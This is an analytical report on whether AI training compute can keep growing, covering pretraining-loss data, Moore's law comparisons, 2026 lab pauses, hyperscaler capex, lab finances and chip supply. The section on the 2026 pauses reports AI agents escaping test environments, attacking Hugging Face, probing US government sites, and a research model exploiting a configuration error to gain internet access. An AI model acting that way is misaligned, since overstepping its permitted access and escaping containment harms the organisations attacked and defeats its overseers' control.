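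The same work found that the newest models had become more expensive to test, because they are larger or reason for longer. This is consistent with falling prices, since last year's best performance can become cheap even as this year's costs more than last year's did when it was new. The falling prices support Hooker's observation that small models catch up quickly, and the rising cost of testing the newest models supports Ord's observation that progress at the frontier requires more computation per use. But falling prices also weaken Ord's argument about consumers. If the price of a fixed capability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, something that costs 1,000 times too much today becomes affordable in three to four and a half years.

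This is good news for a company that wants a stable level of performance, whichever explanation is right. A chip maker or utility needs to know which one is right, because if methods produced most of the recent gains, labs might get further by hiring researchers than by buying hardware. Those researchers would also need compute for their experiments, however.

### Separating compute from methods

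OpenAI released some of the missing data in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, of the company's base models (the models before RL and other later training). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the newest models are below 0.8. OpenAI tested all the models on the same set of code, which it had kept out of training.

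Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This supports Ord's view of those years and suggests that OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2 came mostly from RL and longer reasoning. The later figures count against a permanent stall, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation that pretraining still works.

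The sharp bend in early 2026 should be interpreted with some caution. Mowshowitz notes that the loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. He also relays Ord's concern that the bend could be an artifact of the measurement. The test set comes from OpenAI's codebase, so newer models might also do better on it partly because they trained on more code of that kind.

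Even if the acceleration is real, the published figures don't show what caused it. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, which doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the speed-up in AI research.

OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results after an upgrade to a base model with a loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. To work out how much of that improvement came from better methods, an outsider would need to know both the floor and the compute OpenAI used. If the scaling law's exponent also holds for this set of code, reaching 0.76 without better methods would take about 13 times GPT-4's compute with a floor of 0.50, and about 125 times with a floor of 0.65.

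The most direct test is to train a model with the new methods but the old model's compute. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Suppose OpenAI trained a model with Astra's methods and GPT-5's compute, and tested all three with the same amount of inference. If the new model scored 162, methods would account for 12 of the 17 points and compute for 5. If it scored 153, compute would account for 14. Another run, with GPT-5's methods and Astra's compute, would show whether some of the new methods help only at large scale.

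Labs routinely test new methods on smaller runs before committing to a large one, so they may already have much of this information. Other companies could measure loss on a shared test. Microsoft has done this by running OpenAI's evaluation set on its MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But companies would also have to publish the training compute behind each score, which the leading labs rarely do.

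## The case that the trend is a target the industry sets itself

Labs may multiply their compute every year partly because they expect their rivals to do so, and suppliers may build the capacity because they expect the orders. The compute trend would then be a target the industry sets itself. It would hold as long as enough companies planned for it, and they could abandon it. Moore's law is the best-known case of an industry working to such a target.

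### How Moore's law became a schedule

Gordon Moore's original claim was about cost. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, up to the point where defects ruined too many chips. In 1965, when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, Moore observed that the number of components at this cheapest point had doubled about every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, because some of the earlier growth had come from filling unused space on the chip and little of that space remained. People remember the two-year rate, and the magazine Asterisk misdates it to 1965.

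From the early 1990s, US chip makers wrote the expected rate of progress into shared roadmaps, which became international before the end of the decade. A roadmap listed how small the features on a chip should be in each future year and which manufacturing problems had to be solved by then. Makers of lithography machines could start work years before a customer ordered one, and a chip maker that fell behind schedule had to assume that its rivals would keep to it. The Chip Letter, an industry newsletter, argues that this made Moore's law partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

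The schedule lasted because more customers bought each improved generation of chips, and those sales paid for the research and factories that produced the next. Falling cost per component was essential to this cycle because it let customers get more from each generation without a bigger budget.

Moore's law then slowed at different times on different measures. According to Asterisk, clock speeds have been flat since 2004. The cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometer generation, and later rose. The number of transistors on the best chips kept growing exponentially, but a planner who had counted on cheaper transistors would have gone wrong in 2011.

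### Calendar time or cumulative investment

Moore stated his forecast in years, but progress may have depended on investment rather than time. Under a rival rule, Wright's law, each doubling of an industry's cumulative production brings the same proportional improvement. A similar rule might hold for cumulative investment. While investment grows at a steady rate, so does its running total, so the investment rule and Moore's predict the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. In informal fits to chip data up to about 2010, calendar time does slightly better, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

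The two rules give different forecasts once investment stops growing. Suppose investment has long grown by 15 percent a year and transistor counts have doubled every two years. Total investment to date is then about 7.7 times the latest year's investment, and it rises by 32 percent with each doubling. If yearly investment levels off and only calendar time matters, doublings still take two years each. If total investment matters instead, the next doubling takes two and a half years, the one after that more than three, and the fifth about seven and a half.

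The slowdown would be sharper for AI chips, because most of the money has been spent recently. Hyperscalers have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year. If price-performance has improved 1.4-fold a year over the same period, it has doubled about every two years. If spending then stayed flat and progress depended only on cumulative spending on AI, the next doubling would take almost five years and the one after that more than 14. This is close to a worst case, since AI chips also draw on decades of investment in other chips. But Nesov's forecast for the years after spending reaches a ceiling assumes that price-performance keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, which would be too optimistic if progress depends on cumulative investment.

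### Lu's efficiency doublings

Chien-Ping Lu has put the comparison with Moore's law into an equation. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, assumes that a lab's power budget stays constant while its efficiency, the useful computation it gets from each unit of energy, doubles γ times a year. The lab's compute accumulates from year to year, and its loss falls as follows:

R(t) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1) / (γ ln 2))^(−κ)

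R(t) is the loss after t years as a fraction of the starting loss, and κ is the scaling law's exponent, which Lu sets at 0.048 for large language models. The term in brackets is total compute as a multiple of the first year's. If efficiency never improves, this term is 1 + t, because each further year adds as much compute as the first.

In Lu's example, a lab trains for a year on 100,000 GPUs and reaches a loss of 1.0 nats per token. It wants to reach 0.68, where the model gives the correct next token about a 50 percent probability on average. With κ = 0.048, this takes about 3,000 times as much compute. Without efficiency gains, the lab would need about 3,000 more years, or about 300 million GPUs to finish in one year. If efficiency doubles every two years (γ = 0.5), as transistor counts did under Moore's law, the lab would need about 20 years.

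| Efficiency doublings per year | Time to reach a loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years |
| 2 | 6 years |
| 3 | 4 years |

Faster efficiency gains can also make up for starting with fewer GPUs. Lu compares a lab that starts with 150,000 GPUs and doubles its efficiency twice a year with one that starts with 10,000 and doubles its efficiency three times a year. Both reach the target in about five years.

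The example leaves out the floor in the scaling law. On the text DeepMind used for Chinchilla, the refitted floor is about 1.82 nats per token, so no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.0. Other kinds of text have different floors. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) corrects this by applying the equation only to the loss above the floor. With the exponent of 0.18 from the Chinchilla refit, halving that part of the loss takes 48 years without efficiency gains and about eight years at Moore's pace. With Lu's illustrative exponent of 0.063, it takes about 29 years at Moore's pace. How urgently labs need better efficiency therefore depends heavily on an exponent that researchers have to estimate.

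Lu concludes that repeated efficiency doublings are "not optional", but this follows only because Lu's model holds the power budget constant. Labs have kept increasing their power budgets, and Lu accepts that larger clusters and more power can substitute for some of the efficiency gains. The argument is therefore much stronger for the long run, when budgets can no longer multiply every year, than for the period since 2020.

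The rate at which efficiency doubles is also unclear. Lu's 2025 paper cites an Nvidia claim that AI inference became 45,000 times more energy-efficient in eight years, or about two doublings a year. But Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts the improvement in leading AI supercomputers' energy efficiency at only about 1.34-fold a year, or 0.42 doublings, which is slightly slower than Moore's law. Better training methods add to these gains, and Lu converts an older estimate of algorithmic progress, a doubling every 16 months, into 0.75 doublings a year. Lu warns that these figures measure different things and concludes that AI has no single accepted pace of improvement.

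Some of the recent gains will be hard to repeat. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimates that single-chip inference performance rose about 1,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, as The Chip Letter reports. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions about 12.5, and skipping unimportant calculations about 2. Better manufacturing processes, the part closest to Moore's law, contributed only about 2.5. Engineers can't keep shortening numbers that already have only a few bits, just as Moore's colleagues couldn't keep filling empty space on a chip.

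### Cheaper units or bigger budgets

The compute trend differs from Moore's law mainly in its dependence on rising spending. Under Moore's law, a customer could spend the same amount on each new generation of chips and get about twice as many transistors. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in compute. A lab that stays on this trend for three years has to spend about 43 times as much on a training run.

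The comparison works better for AI that customers already use. The price of a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, which attracts more users, as cheaper transistors did. But the leading labs use this revenue, along with investors' money, to pay for larger training runs. The cycle can continue only if revenue eventually grows as fast as training budgets, and investors have begun to doubt that it will.

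This makes the compute target easier to miss than the Moore's law target. Chip makers missed a roadmap date when they could not solve a technical problem, but a lab that has solved every technical problem can still miss the trend if it cannot borrow enough money.

### Competition in place of a roadmap

The AI industry has no shared roadmap for compute. Lu has proposed one for efficiency, in which companies and policymakers would agree on a target, such as doubling efficiency every six months, and coordinate their plans around it. For now, the closest equivalent is Nvidia's product schedule, which shows customers roughly when better chips will arrive but not how many to buy.

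Competition largely determines how much compute labs buy. A lab can use the scaling law to estimate what a rival would gain from ten times more compute, and therefore what it risks by not expanding its own. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) gives this risk as a main reason big technology companies keep buying compute even when investors react badly.

Competing AI labs have no shared roadmap like the one that let chip makers postpone a target together when a technology was late. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to the others, so the trend is hard for a single lab to abandon. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an agreement among them, or a law that bound them all, could change the trend quickly.

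People can also keep meeting a target by loosening its definition, but planners can then rely on it less. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's cognitive abilities have risen smoothly while public opinion has swung between hype and disappointment. Lockwood, in notes on the essay, compares this to how the chip industry reinterpreted Moore's law to keep it going.

### The pauses of 2026

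In July 2026, employees of the leading labs described the competitive pressure themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, warned that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

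The labs then began to delay some of their own work, mostly after AI agents had escaped their test environments or broken into other organizations' systems.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | RL training of models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
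| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until October 1 |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources toward safety. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

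In September, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on uncontrolled growth in capability, and that governments seek global coordination, especially with China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence that it was safe before taking it further. He also suggested that companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law to coordinate.

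Altman agreed that development should slow, but President Trump did not. After discussing AI safety with President Xi Jinping of China, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Without government support, the labs have only voluntary commitments, which any of them can withdraw.

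OpenAI's second pause was short. The company discovered on September 20 that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has said it expects to pause again as new problems emerge. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

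Anthropic's delay is the most relevant to the compute trend because it affects pretraining. In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January to improve its security and the alignment of its models. No particular incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to safety projects.

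According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei still called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", but said the six-week delay was a substantial concession because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic hopes other labs will copy its safety practices, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race toward more powerful AI by competing at the frontier.

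These delays are small relative to the trend. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises about 20 percent in six weeks, which is far too little to show up in public estimates that range from fourfold to sixfold a year. Regular delays would matter more. If a lab that trained a model every year with five times the compute of the last began taking an extra six weeks over each one, its growth would fall to about 4.2-fold a year.

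### Whether purchases have changed

No public account of these pauses reports that a lab cancelled or reduced a compute order. OpenAI leased its 10 GW campus in August, the month of its first announced pause, and its projected compute spending to 2030 was about the same in December as in July. Anthropic listed larger commitments in its November filing than in its September draft prospectus, though the two totals may not cover the same items. Investors have become more skeptical of AI spending, but The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) attributes this to doubts about revenue.

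Contracts are one reason purchases have not followed the pauses. Anthropic has to pay for most of its committed capacity even if it never uses it. Inc. Russia reports that its agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, is an exception because it allows an exit within 90 days. If Anthropic wanted to cut its compute to slow down, it could start with that agreement.

When a training run starts late, a lab can also use the chips to serve customers, and Anthropic has had more demand than it could meet. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, argues that the economics of the industry would not change even if frontier models improved 20 to 30 percent more slowly, because the shortage of compute limits the market. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is worth about $14 billion, so he has a financial interest in that view. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced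 the delay, which gives no sign that investors feared for its revenue.

A much longer pause could reduce a lab's purchases by letting cheaper models catch up. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already process more than a third of the tokens that businesses use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. A lab that lost customers to these models would need less compute. A utility might see little change in electricity demand, since the open models also have to run in somebody's data center.

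A coordinated slowdown might affect purchases sooner, because no lab would have to fear falling behind. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that a slowdown could also give the labs some financial breathing room, but finds no public evidence that costs motivated their appeals. The effect on purchases would depend largely on what the agreement limited. Amodei's November proposal would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but it would not restrict how many chips a company could buy.

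It is also too early for purchases to show the full effect of Anthropic's November decision to delay pretraining. The company has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of what it orders after that decision will enter service from late 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the compute that arrives earlier comes from decisions it made before the delay.

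## Whether spending can keep rising

The labs' pauses have not slowed spending by the companies that build most of their data centers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity.

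The plans collected in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) add up to about $820 billion for 2026 with Oracle included, although Oracle's part covers its fiscal year to May 2027. In December 2025, forecasters expected these five companies to spend just over $600 billion in 2026, an increase of 36 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). That implies about $440 billion for 2025, so spending is now on course to rise by more than 80 percent.

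The companies have given no figures for 2027, only descriptions such as Amazon's "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four largest are likely to spend $1 trillion, about 37 percent more than in 2026. In August, Nvidia's Colette Kress forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). Even that forecast, from a company that sells much of the equipment, implies growth of only about 58 percent. Either rate would be a marked slowdown from 2026, but last year's forecasts were far too low, and these may be too.

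### Capex has overtaken cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for the buildout with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the five companies' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything. Since early 2023, capex had grown about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on the start date used for the cash flow trend.

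Capex appears to have overtaken operating cash flow on schedule. Fitzgerald reports that free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was negative in the third quarter of 2026 at Amazon, Google and Meta. For the four largest companies together, free cash flow over the previous 12 months fell from $150.6 billion to $62.4 billion in a single quarter, so the third quarter was $88 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025. Their free cash flow for the whole year ending in that 2025 quarter was $209 billion, so they are very unlikely to have generated $88 billion in that quarter alone. Their combined free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore almost certainly negative. Including Oracle would only lower the total, since its capex already exceeded its cash flow in June. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing even earlier, to the second quarter.

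Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative two quarters sooner than Epoch AI's trends implied, and Meta's did so a year sooner. Alphabet's results for the quarter included a European fine and a large bill for chips it intends to sell, so its next quarter may look better. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow, down 27 percent from a year earlier, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

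A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a server at once but counts the cost against its profits over the server's life, which Google puts at six years. All five hyperscalers were profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis, but they now need outside funding to keep increasing capex, and the amount grows quickly. Suppose capex and operating cash flow cross at $800 billion a year. If they keep growing at 70 and 23 percent a year, respectively, the gap is about $380 billion after one year and $2.4 trillion after three.

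### Debt, leases and suppliers' guarantees

Much of the new money is ordinary debt. The five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet also raised $85 billion in equity, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports.

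Leases keep some of the cost out of capex. Meta owns only 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. Other investors put up the rest, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not yet begun. These total more than five times its planned 2026 capex, although they run over several years and include energy.

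The labs have weaker credit than the hyperscalers, so their suppliers help them borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, which provides Anthropic with more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the deal borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

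The interest rates indicate how much lenders value that promise. The largest group of lenders with Broadcom's support receives 5.75 percent, while those without it receive 8.5 percent. The lenders without support are also repaid last, so Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference. Google has made similar promises for $15.2 billion of loans to build data centers for Anthropic.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. This is good evidence that financing won't limit growth in the next year or two. But the companies behind this chip deal want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by 2028, which could require up to about $690 billion at the same cost per gigawatt. Broadcom and Google would then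 have to back far larger sums, or investors would have to lend to the labs without that backing.

Suppliers also invest directly in their customers. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion around its stock market listing in November, including a planned $26 billion from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Some of that money will return to those companies as payment for chips and cloud services. This helps a growing lab buy more, but it concentrates the risk. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would lose a large customer and part of its investment, and would owe money on the data center loans.

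### What the labs spend and earn

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It puts the growth rate at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's own accounts support the fourfold rate, showing that compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were 4.3 times those in the same period of 2025.

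Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic has published its results in a filing to the US securities regulator. OpenAI is still private, and most of its numbers come from press reports that cite investor presentations or unnamed sources.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0B (filing) | About $10B (press reports) |
| Operating loss | $0.6B (filing) | $10.9B or $13.5B (press reports) |
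| Compute spending | About $10B (filing) | $50B planned for all of 2026 (its president's testimony) |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter before returning to a loss in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It had bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is a poor measure of the business's performance. Most of that loss reflects changes in the value of financing agreements as the company's valuation rose, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

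If Anthropic's compute spending keeps quadrupling each year from its current rate of $40 billion a year, the company would spend about $87 billion over the next 12 months and about $350 billion over the 12 months after that. A record share sale at the listing would cover roughly the first year, and revenue would have to pay for most of the second.

OpenAI depends more on investors. The lower loss in the table comes from press reports summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The higher one comes from the Financial Times, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the company would burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than an earlier figure, and $40 billion in 2027.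 The 2027 figure assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue doubled to $70 billion instead and costs stayed as planned, the company would burn about $75 billion.

Reports of OpenAI's current revenue have also conflicted. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company gave an annualized figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. According to *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026), a source told Reuters that $70 billion was a projection for the end of 2026. The lower figure fits the quarterly results better, since $10 billion in a quarter is a rate of $40 billion a year. Revenue was still at about $50 billion at the end of November, so OpenAI would need to grow 40 percent in December to reach the projection.

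### The spending that fourfold growth requires

Revenue on this scale could pay for a few more years of rapid growth at two labs. Once they can no longer raise their share of the world's compute, the whole industry's compute purchases must grow at the same pace to sustain that growth. The required growth factor for spending is the growth factor for compute divided by the growth factor for price-performance.

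If chips deliver 1.3 to 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year, spending must grow 2.7 to 3.1 times a year for the amount of compute bought to quadruple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of US GDP, so spending in 2030 would equal about a sixth to a quarter of current world output. The upper figure is close to all of US GDP. Hardly anyone could finance that unless AI had already made the world economy much larger.

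The next table repeats the calculation for slower growth in spending. The compute column shows the compute bought each year, not the total stock.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute bought per year | Spending in 2030, from $1 trillion in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3× to 1.5× | $1 trillion |
| 40% | 1.8× to 2.1× | $2.7 trillion |
| 70% | 2.2× to 2.6× | $4.9 trillion |
| 170% to 210% | 4× | $19 trillion to $29 trillion |

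The third row is close to the pace since 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in the computing power of chips sold over that period at about 2.5-fold a year. Even this pace would become difficult to sustain by 2030, when spending would equal about 15 percent of today's US GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

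The second row is closer to what large forecasts assume. The Information combines a McKinsey projection of data center demand in 2030 with Nvidia's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt to get nearly $7 trillion of investment. If companies spent that sum between 2027 and 2030, starting with $1 trillion, their spending would grow about 39 percent a year. Even a forecast this large is consistent with compute purchases only doubling each year.

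### The dispute over returns

People who expect a funding gap or a bubble argue that the industry is taking on fixed obligations before it knows what its customers will pay. *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) compares the buildout to a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows to acquire a business and repays the debt from its earnings. The buyout fails if the business earns less than expected, if the earnings arrive too late, or if borrowing becomes more expensive. The essay also raises the question of what happens if the cost of running models falls 100-fold before the equipment has paid for itself.

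At the five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices described earlier, that would take two to three years, well within a server's six-year life. But part of the fall comes from better methods, which also let existing servers handle more work. So as long as demand grows enough to keep servers busy, the revenue from each server falls more slowly than the price of each answer.

Investors have begun to demand more proof that the spending will pay off. Alphabet reported in October that its cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell 12.3 percent in a day. The Nasdaq was more than 11 percent below its early October level when Anthropic listed. Around the start of December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rental rates are falling broadly, and not just for older chips, this is the early sign of a spending ceiling described above, and it reverses the price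 rises of early 2026.

Those who think the spending is justified point to rising sales and unmet demand. In the third quarter, revenue grew 103 percent at Google Cloud, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 39 percent at Amazon's AWS, whose order backlog reached $578 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argued in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for short-term compute also suggests a shortage, at least until September.

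*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) makes the strongest case from revenue that spending can keep rising. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The paper was written in August, before the autumn slowdown. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, and adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $118 billion. The sum is approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

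Cloud revenue is also weaker evidence than it looks, since some of it comes from the labs. The three clouds' revenue was about $39 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while Anthropic's compute bill rose by about $8 billion. If all of that increase went to the three clouds, it would account for a fifth of their growth. OpenAI's payments would add to this share, and because OpenAI is losing money, investors are covering part of those payments.

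### Revenue needed for the next step

By a rough calculation, a year's capex of $1 trillion has to earn about $250 billion of extra revenue a year, before staff and other costs. Google puts about 65 percent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which last six years, and the rest into data centers. With that split, and if the data centers last 20 years, the $1 trillion of capex loses about $126 billion of value a year. A 10 percent return for investors adds $100 billion in the first year, and running costs add about $24 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimates for a 1 GW site.

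The hyperscalers have roughly met this standard so far. The $440 billion they spent in 2025 would need to bring in about $110 billion a year, and the three clouds' revenue is growing by about $157 billion a year. But if capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and then grows 70 percent, the equipment bought in 2028 alone would need to bring in about $425 billion of extra revenue a year. If capex grew fast enough for fourfold compute, that figure would rise to between $670 billion and $770 billion. The whole generative AI market was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye, although better advertising and ordinary cloud services can also pay for some of the capex.

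The labs face earlier tests, which planners can check as results appear.

| What the revenue would support | Revenue needed | By when | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan to burn no more than $40B in 2027 | $105B for the year | 2027 | About $50B annualized |
| Another fourfold rise in Anthropic's compute spending | About $270B annualized | Third quarter of 2027 | $68B annualized |
| A trillion-dollar AI industry, even if models stop improving | Over $300B annualized, both labs | August 2027 | About $118B annualized |
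| A $965B valuation for Anthropic | $345B to $450B for the year | 2030 | $68B annualized |

The second row assumes that Anthropic keeps spending about 59 percent of its revenue on compute. The third row is the threshold from You and Bye, who expect the industry to reach $1 trillion only eventually, as existing models spread. The last row comes from PitchBook (2026), which also assumes a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. Anthropic's listing valued it at well over $1 trillion, so its new shareholders are counting on more than the last row shows.

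Anthropic could reach PitchBook's range by growing 50 to 60 percent a year, much more slowly than it has so far. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) agrees that continued exponential growth would easily cover the company's commitments, but warns that demand for its products may be nearing saturation. The tests for 2027 are much harder to meet. To pass $300 billion by August, the two labs would have to grow roughly 10 percent a month from December, and OpenAI did not grow in October or November.

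## Whether chip and memory production can keep up

Even if the labs and hyperscalers find the money, manufacturers still have to make enough chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that production became a binding constraint on the buildout this year. Demand exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts, and new capacity takes years to build.

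### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. TSMC prints each design onto silicon wafers to produce logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores an AI model's parameters and feeds them to the logic dies at high speed. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC and the memory makers depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

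Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of leading-edge wafers. Phones, computers and networking equipment use most of the remaining wafers, so a designer that needs more can outbid other customers. If the four doubled their wafer use every year and total supply did not grow, they would be using 96 percent of that supply after three years. They would need new capacity to double their HBM use even once.

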